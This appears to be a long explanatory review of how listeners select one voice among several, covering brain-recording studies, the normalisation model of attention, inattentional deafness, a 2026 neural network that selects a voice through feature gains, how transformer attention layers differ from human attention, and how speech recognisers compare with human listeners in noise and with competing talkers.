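Brain recordings can show, without relying on the listener's report, whether the brain processes ignored speech. In 2012 Nima Mesgarani and Edward Chang recorded brain activity from three people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of the brain for their treatment. The researchers used brain responses to single talkers to fit a decoder, a program that estimates a sound's spectrogram from the brain's response. The patients then listened to two talkers at once and reported what one of them had said.

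The spectrogram decoded from signals in nonprimary auditory cortex resembled the attended talker's speech more than the ignored talker's, according to the account in Kiremitçi, Yilmaz and colleagues (2021), *Attentional Modulation of Hierarchical Speech Representations in a Multitalker Environment*. The decoder had been trained only on single voices, so its training couldn't have biased it toward the attended talker. Nonprimary auditory cortex processes sound after primary auditory cortex, where sound information first reaches the cortex.

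The preference for the attended talker is much weaker in primary auditory cortex, the earlier stage, than in the superior temporal gyrus, a nonprimary area. In *Hierarchical Encoding of Attended Auditory Objects in Multi-talker Speech Perception*, O'Sullivan, Herrero and colleagues (2019) recorded from both areas with electrodes inside the skull. Primary auditory cortex responded to both talkers whichever one the person attended to, while the superior temporal gyrus mainly represented the attended talker.

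Kiremitçi and colleagues measured activity across the whole brain with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. It locates activity to within a few millimetres, but its signal changes slowly, over seconds. Five people first listened to ten stories, each told by one speaker, for more than two hours in total. For each small region of the brain, they fitted models that predicted activity from the speech's energy at different frequencies, the mouth movements that produce its sounds, and the meanings of its words.

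About five and a half months later, the same people heard some of these stories in pairs, one told by a man and one by a woman, with both voices in both ears. They heard each pair twice and attended to a different speaker each time, so every story was the target once and the distractor once. The researchers predicted brain activity from a weighted mixture:

prediction = w × (prediction from the attended story) + (1 − w) × (prediction from the ignored story)

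If the best value of w is 0.5, the region represents both stories equally, and if it is close to 1, the attended story dominates. In the left primary auditory cortex, the best mixture weighted the two stories equally for sound frequencies and slightly favoured the attended story for mouth movements. In a neighbouring region, it strongly favoured the attended story for meaning. The effect of attention generally grew from earlier to later stages in the left hemisphere, but this pattern was less consistent in the right.

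The same method can detect traces of the ignored story. If including that story improves the predictions for a brain region, that region must carry some information about it. Including the mouth movements from the ignored story improved the predictions in primary auditory cortex and some nearby areas. Including its meaning improved them in only one region, part of the right superior temporal sulcus.

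Teoh, Ahmed and Lalor (2022), in *Attention Differentially Affects Acoustic and Phonetic Feature Encoding in a Multispeaker Environment*, found no clear evidence that the brain identifies even the speech sounds of an ignored voice. They used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and tracks rapid changes well but locates them poorly. Fourteen people heard 40 one-minute excerpts from two Sherlock Holmes novels, with a man's voice on one side and a woman's on the other. After each excerpt they answered multiple-choice questions about both stories, getting 73.2% right for the attended story and 27.2% for the ignored one, where guessing would give 25%.

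The researchers first predicted the EEG from the acoustics of each voice, including the moments when sounds began. They then added 19 phonetic features, which describe how a speaker produces each speech sound, for example whether the vocal cords vibrate. A man and a woman produce acoustically different versions of the same speech sound. If adding phonetic features improves the prediction, the brain is probably sorting the sounds into categories and not just responding to their acoustics.

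Adding the features improved the prediction for the attended voice but not clearly for the ignored one. The effect of attention was strongest about 150 to 250 milliseconds after a sound. For the ignored voice, the data favoured no phonetic processing over some by only about two to one. This is weak evidence, so Teoh and colleagues don't rule out such processing.

*Distinct neural encoding of glimpsed and masked speech in multitalker situations* conflicts more directly with the EEG result. Its recordings from auditory cortex showed responses to both talkers' phonetic features wherever those were audible in the mixture. In primary auditory cortex, these responses appeared after about 110 milliseconds and didn't depend on attention. When the other voice masked a speech sound, the brain represented the sound's features only if the sound came from the target. The brain also encoded the beginnings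 of words only for the target, which is hard to reconcile with the fMRI evidence that one region represented the ignored story's meaning.

Differences in method could explain some of this disagreement. The skull blurs the signals that reach the scalp, so EEG may miss a weak response that electrodes in the brain can detect. The fMRI evidence for ignored meaning has other weaknesses. All five listeners had heard the stories before, which would have made stray words easier to recognise. They also listened for 10 to 15 minutes at a time, and if they switched to the wrong story for a few seconds, fMRI would be too slow to distinguish this from continuous processing of the ignored voice. The EEG listeners had the help of voices on opposite sides, and they heard the ignored excerpts in random order, which made that story harder to follow.

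All these recordings best fit Treisman's proposal that the ignored voice is weakened. They are hard to reconcile with a filter that removes that voice before it reaches the cortex, and they give little support to the idea that the brain fully understands both voices. The results conflict on whether enough of the ignored voice remains for the brain to identify speech sounds or words.

Brain recordings can also help explain why some listeners understand more than others. *Attentional engagement with target and distractor streams predicts speech comprehension* (2025) used EEG to measure how listeners processed both voices, from acoustics to higher-level features of language. How well they understood the speech was related to their responses to both the target and the distractor, so measuring only the response to the target would miss part of what makes selection succeed or fail.

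### Gain and normalisation

The best-known mathematical account of how attention could strengthen one source and weaken another comes from research on vision. In Reynolds and Heeger (2009), *The Normalization Model of Attention*, attention multiplies the input to neurons that respond to the attended object or place. Each neuron's input is then divided by a measure of the activity around it, a step called normalisation. Leaving aside a threshold below which a neuron doesn't fire, the response R is

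R = A × E ÷ (S + σ)

E is the input the neuron gets from the things it is tuned to. A is the attentional gain, which is 1 for neurons that attention doesn't affect and greater than 1 for those it boosts. S is the suppression, a weighted average of A × E over a broad group of neurons with different tuning. The constant σ (sigma) controls how strong the input must be to produce a given response.

Suppose one neuron prefers upward motion and another prefers downward motion. Two patches of dots, one moving up and the other down, lie in both neurons' receptive fields. Each patch gives the neuron that prefers its direction an input of 10 and the other neuron nothing. S is the average of the two neurons' inputs, σ is 2, and attention has a gain of 3. When the viewer attends elsewhere, S is 10 and each neuron's response is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83. When the viewer attends to upward motion, the upward neuron's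 input rises to 30 while the other's stays at 10. S rises to 20, and the responses are 30 ÷ 22, or 1.36, and 10 ÷ 22, or 0.45.

| What the viewer sees and attends to | "Up" neuron | "Down" neuron |
|---|---:|---:|
| Upward patch alone, attention elsewhere | 1.43 | 0 |
| Both patches, attention elsewhere | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Both patches, attention to upward motion | 1.36 | 0.45 |
| Both patches, attention to downward motion | 0.45 | 1.36 |

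Attending to upward motion almost restores the response the "up" neuron had when the upward patch was alone. It also nearly halves the response of the "down" neuron, whose own input and gain haven't changed. This suppression comes entirely from the stronger activity next to it. Without normalisation, attention would strengthen the target but leave the distractor as strong as before.

The model also helps explain a disagreement between experiments on monkeys. Neurons in visual cortex respond more strongly as a pattern's contrast increases, until they approach a maximum. One experiment found that attention had its largest effect at intermediate contrasts and only a modest effect at high contrasts. Another found that attention increased responses by about 80% at low contrast and still increased them by about 20% at high contrast.

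Reynolds and Heeger suggest that the size of the pattern and the spread of attention caused the difference. When the pattern is small and attention covers a wide area, the gain multiplies the input and the suppression equally, so attention acts like an increase in contrast. As a share of the maximum, the response at contrast c is then

r = c ÷ (c + σ ÷ γ)

where γ (gamma) is the gain. With σ at 20% contrast and a gain of 2, attention raises the response to a 5% pattern from 0.20 to 0.33, an increase of two thirds. For an 80% pattern the response rises only from 0.80 to 0.89, because the neuron is already near its maximum. If the pattern is large and attention covers only its centre, the gain doesn't multiply the suppression from the surrounding part. Attention can then make a substantial difference even at high contrast.

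The first experiment did use smaller patterns relative to the area each neuron responded to. But Reynolds and Heeger adjusted the model's settings to resemble the results, and neither experiment measured how widely the monkeys spread their attention. In the model, a single rule could produce both results, but confirming that it did so in the monkeys would require experiments that control the spread of attention.

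For this account to apply to hearing, the gain would have to strengthen neurons tuned to some feature of the target voice, such as its pitch or direction. This would explain why Brungart's listeners had so much trouble with sentences spoken by the same person, at the same level and in the same place, because those sentences had no lasting difference in these features for the gain to strengthen. A 2026 study uses a neural network to test whether such gains are enough to select a voice. The recordings from people suggest that attention has most of its effect beyond the first cortical stage.

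The model would leave a weakened response to the distractor, as Treisman proposed. To explain why a name gets through when other words don't, it would also need something like Treisman's lower threshold for important words.

### What people miss while attending

Selecting one source can leave people unaware of obvious events elsewhere. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to watch a video and count the passes made by one of two basketball teams. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

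Polly Dalton and Nick Fraenkel produced a similar effect with sound. They recorded two women talking and two men talking in the same room, while another man walked through repeating "I'm a gorilla" for 19 seconds. Most people following the women's conversation didn't notice him, but most of those following the men's did. This pattern of inattentional deafness would be expected if attention applied a gain to features, because strengthening the response to men's voices would also strengthen the response to the intruder's voice.

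People can also miss changes in a voice they are attending to, a failure called change deafness. When Michael Vitevitch had people shadow a list of words, at least 40% failed to notice that a different talker had taken over halfway through. They repeated both talkers' words, so they must have heard the words without keeping track of who said them. Cherry's listeners, by contrast, nearly always noticed when a man's voice in the ignored ear changed to a woman's.

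Demands on vision can affect hearing too. James Macdonald and Nilli Lavie found that people were much more likely to miss a tone while making a difficult visual judgement than while making an easy one. This supports perceptual load theory, at least when a visual task competes with a simple sound, and suggests the two senses share some capacity.

As with names, the identity of an unexpected object can affect whether people notice it. In the first of four experiments in *Are Familiar Objects More Likely to Be Noticed* (Ding, Simons and colleagues, 2024), people noticed a simple drawing of a face more often when it was upright than when it was inverted or scrambled. An inverted face has the same lines and contrast as an upright one, so contrast with the background can't explain the difference. The brain must have responded to the arrangement of the features before the person became aware of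 the face.

Expertise doesn't prevent these failures. In 2013 Trafton Drew and colleagues added a picture of a gorilla to a set of lung scans and asked 24 radiologists to search the scans for signs of cancer. Twenty didn't report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that most of them had looked directly at it.

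## A neural network that selects a voice by feature gains

Reynolds and Heeger's model predicts how attention changes the responses of neurons, but not which word a listener will report in a crowded room. Earlier models of hearing couldn't predict this either. Some networks trained to recognise words matched the pattern of people's scores in many kinds of noise, but when they received two voices, nothing indicated which one to report.

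In *Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures*, Griffith, Hess and McDermott (2026) gave a network a sample of the target's voice and a way to turn that sample into gains. They trained it only to report the right word, not to imitate people. They then tested people and the network on the same kinds of listening task to find out whether gains are enough to produce both the successes and the failures of human listening.

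### The task and the training

Each trial starts with a cue, two seconds of the target talker speaking alone, which reveals what the target sounds like and where the voice comes from. The listener then hears a two-second mixture in which the same person says something else while other sounds play, and has to report the word the target is saying halfway through. There are 800 possible answers.

The researchers trained the network on almost four million examples made from recorded English speech and everyday sounds. Each mixture had one to six distractors, with an SNR from −10 to +10 dB. A simulation placed the sounds in 1,800 virtual rooms and computed what would reach each ear, including echoes.

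Parts of the training were designed to block shortcuts. In half the examples, all the distractors came from the same place as the target, so the network couldn't succeed by location alone. The researchers also filtered some recordings to change their sound quality, because the network might otherwise have matched the cue to the target by the sound of the microphone instead of the voice.

### From the cue to the gains

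The network's first stage is a fixed simulation of the cochlea that splits the sound at each ear into 40 frequency bands. Seven to ten blocks follow, depending on the version. Each block detects patterns across neighbouring frequencies and moments in the previous block's output, and these patterns are the network's features. The final stage assigns a probability to each of the 800 words.

The cue passes through the network first. At each stage, the network averages each feature's activity over the two seconds and stores the result as a memory of the cue. Averaging removes the order of the sounds, so the memory can record lasting properties such as pitch and location better than it can record a sequence of words.

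A formula then converts each feature's memory value, m, into a gain, g:

g = θ₁ + (1 − θ₁) ÷ (1 + e^(−θ₂(m − θ₃)))

This is an S-shaped curve. θ₁ is the lowest gain, θ₂ controls how steeply the curve rises, and θ₃ is the memory value at which the gain is halfway between θ₁ and 1. Training sets these three numbers separately for each stage, and all the features at a stage share them. The main version of the network applies gains at eight stages, so the gain functions account for 24 of its 62.6 million adjustable numbers.

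The mixture then passes through the same network. At each stage, the network multiplies every feature's activity by that feature's gain, which stays constant throughout the mixture. The next block begins by normalising the result, which means subtracting the average activity from each value, dividing by the standard deviation, and then applying a learned rescaling.

Suppose the target has a low voice and the distractor has a high one. The table shows three features at one moment, using invented numbers and leaving out the learned rescaling. In this example, θ₁ = 0.1, θ₂ = 4 and θ₃ = 1.

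| Feature | Memory of cue | Gain | Activity in mixture | Activity × gain | Normalised without gain | Normalised with gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low pitch | 2 | 0.98 | 4 | 3.94 | 0 | 1.40 |
| High pitch | 0 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.70 | 1.22 | −0.84 |
| Found in both voices | 1 | 0.55 | 2 | 1.10 | −1.22 | −0.56 |

Without the gains, the distractor's high pitch is the strongest feature. The gains put the target's low pitch well ahead, even though they also reduce it slightly. As long as θ₁ is between 0 and 1, no gain can exceed 1, so the network selects a voice by turning down features that were weak in the cue. *How the brain handles the "cocktail party problem"*, from MIT News, describes the mechanism as amplifying the target's features. This is true only in a relative sense, and normalisation turns the suppression of other features into an advantage for the target.

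### How the network compares with people

In the main test, 195 native English speakers listened online, with the same signal in both ears so that location couldn't help them. The talkers were new to both the people and the network. People typed their answers and could enter only the network's 800 words. An answer counted as correct if it matched any of those words that the target talker said, because people might understand the target but report a word next to the middle one.

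The distractors included one, two or four talkers, eight-talker babble, a person speaking Mandarin, steady noise, instrumental music and recordings of everyday scenes. The SNR ranged from −9 to +3 dB. The network's accuracy was close to people's overall and changed in a similar way with the SNR and the type of distractor. Both people and the network did better when the distractor was noise than when it was speech. The researchers had excluded clips labelled as music from the training sounds, so music was a kind of distractor that the network had not trained on.

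A harder test of performance in noise compared the network's accuracy with that of 47 people who had listened to speech in 43 background textures at −3 dB. The correlation was 0.98 after a correction for measurement error. The result with a single competing talker is more informative, because earlier networks had already reproduced human patterns in noise but could not match human performance with a competing talker.

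People and the network both did better when the distractor's sex differed from the target's, as Brungart's listeners had. They also did better when the distractor spoke Mandarin instead of English. The network had trained only on English speech, so its language experience was similar to the listeners'. Differences in recording quality may also have contributed, because the English distractors came from the same collection of recordings as the targets and the Mandarin ones came from another.

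The researchers counted a confusion whenever a listener reported one of the distractor's words. Confusions were uncommon, but they were more frequent at lower SNRs and when the two talkers were of the same sex. The network's confusions followed the same pattern at nearly the same rates, though people made slightly more. Griffith and colleagues conclude that some failures of selection are unavoidable when voices share features, and that people probably add others through lapses of attention. The network's errors can't come from such lapses, which supports this conclusion. But a network with a different design might make fewer errors with the same voices.

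Another experiment tested whether the network depended on harmonic relations, one of the cues people use to group sounds. The researchers resynthesised the speech with its harmonics in place, with each harmonic above the lowest shifted by up to 30%, or with the harmonics replaced by a whisper-like noise. When the target spoke alone, 90 listeners understood all three versions about equally well. With a competing talker at 0 dB, they did slightly worse when the harmonics were shifted and much worse when both voices were whispered. The network showed the same pattern, although nobody had programmed it to use harmonics.

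The network also had to learn whether location was useful. To test this without giving one ear a better SNR, the researchers placed two distractors symmetrically on either side of a target in front. Moving them outwards from 0° to 40° lowered the network's threshold by about as much as it had for 18 people in an earlier experiment. The tests differed slightly, because the people knew the first word of the target's sentence and that it would come from the front, whereas the network received a sample of the target's voice.

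The network also benefited when the precedence effect created the illusion that the distractor was separated from the target. It recognised more of the target's words when the distractor was made to seem 60° to the side than when the distractor played only from the target's position. An earlier experiment found the same benefit in 56 people. The researchers suggest that training in rooms with echoes taught the network to discount the direction of late-arriving sound. People are thought to have the precedence effect for the same reason.

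### Predictions about location

Testing a person on a few hundred trials takes hours, but the researchers could run the network on every combination of target and distractor positions. Two patterns stood out in the results, and the researchers tested whether people showed them too, using a hemisphere of loudspeakers two metres from the listener.

Moving a distractor to the side helped the network far more than moving it up or down by the same angle. Earlier studies of vertical separation had given mixed results, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had compared the two directions in the same setting. They tested 33 people with distractors 10° or 60° from the target, and the SRT improved much more with horizontal separation than with vertical.

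The network also selected voices more precisely in front than at the side. For a target straight ahead, a small horizontal separation was enough to improve accuracy, while a target at 90° needed a much larger one. The same was true of 28 people who faced either the loudspeaker playing the target or a point 90° away from it.

Both patterns make sense given how ears work. A sound's horizontal position changes the differences between the sounds reaching the two ears, and these differences change fastest near the front. Vertical position mostly changes the sound within each ear, and a second voice can obscure those changes. Griffith and colleagues found signs of these effects in the output of the simulated cochlea, before the network applies any gains. The predictions are therefore good evidence that the network uses location much as people do, but weaker evidence that people use feature gains,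 since other selection methods that rely on the same ears might produce similar results. The researchers didn't preregister the experiments.

People scored somewhat higher than the network in both experiments. They began at about its level and then improved, possibly because they adapted to the sound of the room. The network couldn't improve because its weights didn't change after training.

### Where selection happens in the network

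In recordings from people, the attended voice dominates more in later parts of the auditory cortex than in the first. To test whether the network does the same, the researchers played it the target voice alone, the distractor voice alone and the mixture, always with the target's cue. At each stage of the network, they measured how similar the activity for the mixture was to the activity for each voice alone.

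In the early stages, the network's response to the mixture resembled its responses to the two voices about equally, and only in the later stages did it clearly resemble the response to the target voice more. All ten trained versions of the network showed this pattern, but untrained versions with random weights did not, so it must have come from training. The network could apply gains at every stage, and training produced a working solution that included late selection.

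Griffith and colleagues use "late" to mean later in sensory processing, whereas Anthony and Diana Deutsch had proposed that selection happens after the brain has worked out the meaning of every word. Griffith and colleagues caution that the best stage for selection could depend on the task and the network's design. Their result may explain the pattern in the cortex, but it can't rule out a simpler explanation, such as a lack of suitable connections to earlier areas.

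### Which parts of the design matter

The researchers then trained four alternative networks on the same examples. The first had no gain functions. It received the cue and the mixture together as input and could learn its own way of using the cue. The second applied gains only at the simulated cochlea, and the third only after the last block. The fourth applied gains at every stage, but after normalisation instead of before it.

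The table compares each design with people across all 200 experimental conditions. The first measure, r², is the share of the variation in people's results that the network's results account for. The second, the root-mean-square error, is the typical difference between the network's results and people's, in percentage points.

| Design | r² | Typical difference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gains at every stage, before normalisation | 0.96 | 7 |
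| Gains at the simulated cochlea only | 0.92 | 13 |
| No gains, cue supplied as extra input | 0.86 | 16 |
| Gains at every stage, after normalisation | 0.87 | 17 |
| Gains after the last block only | 0.45 | 22 |

The researchers trained ten versions of the full design, with different numbers and sizes of blocks. Even the version least like people had a typical difference of 12 points, which is smaller than that of any alternative. But they trained only one version of each alternative, so it isn't clear how much the alternatives' results would vary.

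With gains only at the cochlea, the network can only turn down some of the 40 frequency bands at each ear. This works fairly well, but two voices share many of the same bands. Gains only after the last block fail because features there respond mainly to words and much of the information about location is gone. The network with only these late gains got no benefit from separating the voices in space. The full design can use location and voice at the stages where the network represents them best.

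The invented example shows why the order of gain and normalisation might matter. If normalisation comes first, the three features have values of 0, 1.22 and −1.22, and multiplying by the gains gives 0, 0.14 and −0.67. The distractor's high pitch is now much weaker, but the target's low pitch stays at 0, still below the distractor's. In this example, suppressing the distractor raises the target only when normalisation comes after the gains.

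The network without gains learned to follow the cue, but less well than the full design. An earlier version of the work, *Human-like feature attention emerges in task-optimized models of the cocktail party problem* (Griffith, Hess and McDermott, 2024), found that this network reported the distractor's words much more often than people did. According to the 2026 paper, a large enough network without gains could probably match the full design if it had enough training data, perhaps by learning to imitate gains. So built-in gains make human-like selection easier to learn, but they may not be necessary.

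### Earlier work with images

The idea of putting feature gains into a working network came from vision research. Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, took VGG-16, a network trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, and replaced its last layer with yes-or-no classifiers for 20 kinds of object. They tested whether the network could detect a particular kind of object in difficult images, made by overlaying two photographs or placing four in a grid. It scored 64.4% on the overlaid images and 55.6% on the grids, compared with 50% for guessing.

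The researchers directed the network towards one kind of object by strengthening the features that responded most to it and weakening those that responded least. These gains raised the scores by 18.8 and 22.8 percentage points when applied at the last convolutional layer, and helped less at earlier layers. These are best-case figures, because the researchers chose the most effective strength for each layer and kind of object. When they made the gains too strong, the network produced more and more false positives.

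Gains therefore worked best near the end of this network, while the speech network with gains only at the end did worst. The tasks probably explain most of the difference. Lindsay and Miller's network had to find a kind of object, which is what the last layers of an image classifier represent. The speech network had to use a talker's voice and location to find a word, and its last stages had already lost much of the information about location.

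Lindsay and Miller also found that a feature's preference for an object was a poor guide to whether strengthening that feature would help the network detect the object. Even at the later layers, strengthening some features that responded strongly to an object made the network less likely to report it. In the middle layers, gains based on each feature's effect on the answer worked better than gains based on its preference. The speech network avoids this mismatch to some extent, because training adjusts the features and the gain functions together.

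Their test was also easier than ordinary classification. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* points out that yes-or-no classifiers constrain the features less than the original choice among 1,000 classes does. Griffith and colleagues had their network choose among the same 800 words for every cue.

### What the speech network leaves out

The speech network's only task is to report a single word from a two-second clip, always after receiving a clean sample of the target's voice. It never has to follow a conversation. Shortening the sample to half a second made little difference to its accuracy or to people's, but the network still needs a recording. Hess (2026), in *Solving the cocktail party problem with a design inspired by the brain*, notes that people can also decide to listen to "the person on my left" without first hearing that person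 alone.

Vision researchers have tried to cover more kinds of attention in one model. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* tests a single design on tasks including recognising objects, searching for a target and separating a figure from its background.

The speech network's gains are also less flexible than human attention. They depend only on the cue, so they can't adjust to the distractor or become more precise as the target keeps talking. People can follow a voice whose features change over time. They can also try harder when listening gets difficult, and the network has no equivalent of that effort.

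It also isn't settled that people select voices by their separate features. *Perception of dynamic multi-speaker auditory scenes under different modes of attention* (2025) notes that nobody has yet clearly shown, in hearing, the suppression of unattended features that would indicate independent feature filters. Attention to a feature might be an early sign of attention to a whole voice, or the two might be separate processes that work together. The network selects a voice by suppressing features, so looking for this suppression in listeners would directly test whether people select voices the same way.

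The experiments show that gains, combined with learned features and normalisation, are enough for a network to select a voice about as well as people do on this task. They don't show that the brain uses the same method. MIT News claims more than the experiments support when it calls the work the first to show that an extra boost is enough to explain how the brain solves the cocktail party problem.

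Griffith and colleagues disturbed the network only with noise, music, speech and other ordinary sounds, not with adversarial perturbations computed to make it fail. Its close match to people on those sounds therefore doesn't show whether it would resist such perturbations. The gain functions are smooth, so an attacker with access to the network could compute gradients through them as through its other layers, and could perturb the cue as well as the mixture.

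### Attention layers are not selective attention

Many current speech recognisers are transformers, networks that rely on components called attention layers. These layers do a different job from the gains in Griffith and colleagues' network, so their name is not evidence that transformers are good at following one talker.

A transformer represents its input as a series of parts, such as short slices of sound. For each slice, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of slice i with the key of every slice j by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Dividing by the square root of the length of the lists, d, gives a score:

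s_ij = (q_i · k_j) ÷ √d

The layer converts the scores for slice i into weights that add up to 1, using the same formula that turns class scores into probabilities. Its output for that slice is the weighted average of all the slices' values. If there are two slices with scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is mostly the first slice's value.

A self-attention layer computes its weights from the input it is processing, since the queries and keys both come from that input. Training fixes how the layer computes the weights, but it needs no outside signal to indicate what matters. The speech network instead sets its gains from an earlier sound and keeps them the same until the mixture ends. People can redirect their attention on instruction even when what they see or hear hasn't changed. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* (Lindsay, 2020) describes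 experiments in which participants are cued to attend to a new colour or shape on each trial, although a striking distractor can still capture their attention.

A person following a voice also keeps the same target in mind from one word to the next. An attention layer has no separate store for a target, and each slice has its own query, so one slice may draw on the first talker and the next on the second. Griffith and colleagues make this distinction, saying that transformer attention isn't directed at a particular object or sound source.

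This applies to the attention layer alone. A whole transformer can learn to favour a target talker if its input specifies the target, through a sample of the talker's voice or a written instruction, because the queries and keys can then reflect that cue. Without such a cue and suitable training, attention layers do not make a recogniser favour one voice over another.

Human attention and attention layers also differ in capacity. Lindsay defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources. Cherry's listeners could repeat one message but reported almost nothing of the other. In an attention layer, the weights for one slice must add up to 1, so a larger weight for one part of the input leaves less for the rest. But every slice has its own set of weights, and the layer usually computes several sets per slice in parallel. Some can give more weight to the target while others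 give more to the distractor, so processing one voice need not reduce processing of the other. Transformers have practical limits on memory and input length, but these don't restrict them to one source.

Attention layers may be more like grouping, the step that assigns parts of a scene to the same source. *Self-supervised transformers predict dynamics of object-based attention in humans* uses a transformer to model how attention spreads through an object from a starting point, and proposes that such networks are a plausible mechanism for grouping features into objects. The starting point still has to come from outside the model, for example from the dot that people in the experiment had to look at.

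## Speech recognisers in noise and among competing talkers

In the late 1990s speech recognisers made far more mistakes than people, both on sentences read aloud in a quiet room and on noisy or spontaneous speech. The best recognisers now match or beat listeners on several tests with noise. Results with competing talkers vary much more, partly because an ordinary recogniser is given no information about which voice to transcribe.

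### Steady and background noise

In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared native British English listeners with two recognisers, Meta's wav2vec 2.0 and OpenAI's Whisper. They added either pub noise or speech-shaped noise, which is static with its energy at the same frequencies as speech, to recorded sentences. They varied the SNR and used recordings made with and without a face mask.

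In the University of Zurich's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*, human listeners did better than wav2vec 2.0 and the small version of Whisper. Whisper large-v3 did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, where the paper describes the two as on par. The words in the sentences were hard to predict from the ones before them, so Whisper's lead can't come mainly from guessing words from context. Pub noise usually includes other people talking, which may be why Whisper did no better than the listeners there.

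De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe recordings of about 11 seconds each, which they could pause and replay. The noisy recordings had SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB. Seven recognisers transcribed the same recordings. The table gives word accuracy (100% minus the WER) for people and five of the recognisers.

| Listener or recogniser | Clean speech | Noisy speech |
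|---|---:|---:|
| People | 95.1% | 85.6% |
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% |
| Whisper base (multilingual) | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 96.1% | 70.2% |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% |

In tests by De Oliveira and colleagues, people and speech recognisers all scored within four points of each other on clean speech. In noise the scores spread over 37 points, and Parakeet, a recogniser from Nvidia, made about a third as many errors as people. Whisper base was level with people in noise and fell several points behind them on some recordings processed by noise-removal programs. These results don't quite support the researchers' claim that Parakeet and Whisper beat people in all settings.

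The scoring helped the recognisers in two ways. First, the researchers capped the error for each recording at 100%, the score for a blank transcript. Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a word or phrase, and without the cap its WER reached 2,161% in the worst case. Second, listeners had to tag speech they couldn't make out, whereas a recogniser usually writes something. WER counts wrong and missing words equally, so guessing a word instead of leaving it out doesn't increase the error, and the guess is sometimes right.

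The cap matters less for Parakeet, because the runaway repetitions came from Whisper. But the paper says only that the listeners came from diverse backgrounds. If some were listening in a second language, native speakers might have come closer to the best recognisers.

Removing the noise beforehand didn't help people or the best recognisers. Listeners recognised 85.6% of the words in the noisy recordings, but no more than 81.2% after any of the five noise-removal programs. Parakeet fell from 95.0% to at most 89.8%. Only the weaker recognisers improved, with wav2vec 2.0 rising from 70.2% to as much as 81.1%. Brungart and colleagues could make a mixture easier to understand by deleting its noisy parts because they had the separate recordings. A program that has only the mixture damages some of the speech and adds distortions that were probably rare in the recognisers' training data.

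Kim, Chernyak and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise*, tested four recognisers on speech in noise from people speaking a second language. Here too, Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners.

Whisper does less well on the speech-in-noise tests that audiologists use to diagnose hearing loss. Hoffner, Weihe and colleagues (2025) gave it such tests in *Hearing deficits of transformer-based ASR for anechoic and spatial signals*. The largest version performed like a person with a mild hearing impairment on unpredictable US English sentences when speech and noise came from the same direction. With German speech its SRT was 4.9 dB worse, so the speech had to be about three times as powerful relative to the noise. In rooms with echoes, the gap between Whisper and people was at least 5.9 dB.

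The room tests used German, so the minimum gap of 5.9 dB may reflect the language as well as the echoes. If German puts Whisper at the same 4.9 dB disadvantage in every room, the echoes account for only about 1 dB of that minimum. Listeners in a room also benefit from two ears and the precedence effect, while Whisper processes a single channel of sound.

Hoffner and colleagues estimate from the difference between the languages that Whisper could outperform people with normal hearing on US English without echoes. They didn't measure this directly, and the estimate is hard to reconcile with the mild impairment they found in English, unless Whisper does much better on more predictable sentences. Stanford Medicine's *Fitzgerald Compares Human and Machine Speech Recognition in Noise* places modern recognisers in a similar range, from normal to mildly impaired relative to human listeners.

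In these results, the best recognisers are close to human level for English in noise. Whether humans or recognisers do better depends on the sentences, the noise and the room, and a difference of a few decibels is enough to reverse the ranking. The evidence is weaker for other languages.

Whisper seems to achieve this while retaining information about the noise into its later layers. Gessinger and colleagues describe experiments by Yuan Gong and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers to identify the background sound from Whisper's internal activity. The classifiers succeeded even with activity from the later layers, and Whisper tended to lose less accuracy with the sounds they identified best. Gong and colleagues conclude that Whisper recognises speech in a way that depends on the type of noise. Exceptions included sheep, clapping and a hand saw, which the classifiers identified well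 but which still disrupted Whisper's transcripts.

### A test on which machines fail

*Moravec's Paradox* (Noever and McKee, 2025) reports a far larger gap in people's favour. Its "auditory Turing test" has 131 clips, including speech in noise, overlapping voices, reversed speech, words with altered sounds and audio CAPTCHAs. The best of seven models, a version of GPT-4o that accepts audio, got nine clips right, or 6.9%. Nine human listeners averaged 52%. The paper reaches its headline figure of 917 challenges by counting each clip once per model.

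Whisper base got six of the 131 clips right, yet in the experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues it matched people, with about 85% of words correct in ordinary noise. The size of the recognisers therefore can't explain these scores, and the clips themselves are a more likely cause, since puzzles of this kind are designed to defeat machines. The scoring probably contributes too, because each clip seems to be marked right or wrong as a whole, so an answer with one wrong digit can score the same as a blank one.

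The human result is also unreliable. Individual listeners scored between 30% and 83%, and the paper's timing figures suggest that they heard only 23 clips. Noever and McKee call human performance near-perfect, but the average was 52%. For the models, they list 262 "tests with errors", which is exactly the number of clips in two models' tests, and two of the seven models had no correct answers. Those two may have failed to run at all.

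The tests covered Whisper's three smallest versions and the version that OpenAI offers online, but none was identified as large-v3. The results show that it is possible to build audio puzzles on which people beat these models by a wide margin. They are limited evidence about ordinary noise, where studies with more listeners and larger recognisers found that people and machines performed roughly equally well.

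In the test, specifying that two people were speaking barely improved the recogniser's accuracy, but separating the voices with a program before transcription improved it significantly. This suggests that the recogniser failed on the overlapping clips because it couldn't separate or select the voices, not because it couldn't recognise the words.

### Overlapping voices without a cue

Noever and McKee found that when two people talked at once, a recogniser built for one talker often followed the louder voice or alternated between the two. It may also transcribe both, which can raise the WER above 100% even if it gets every target word right.

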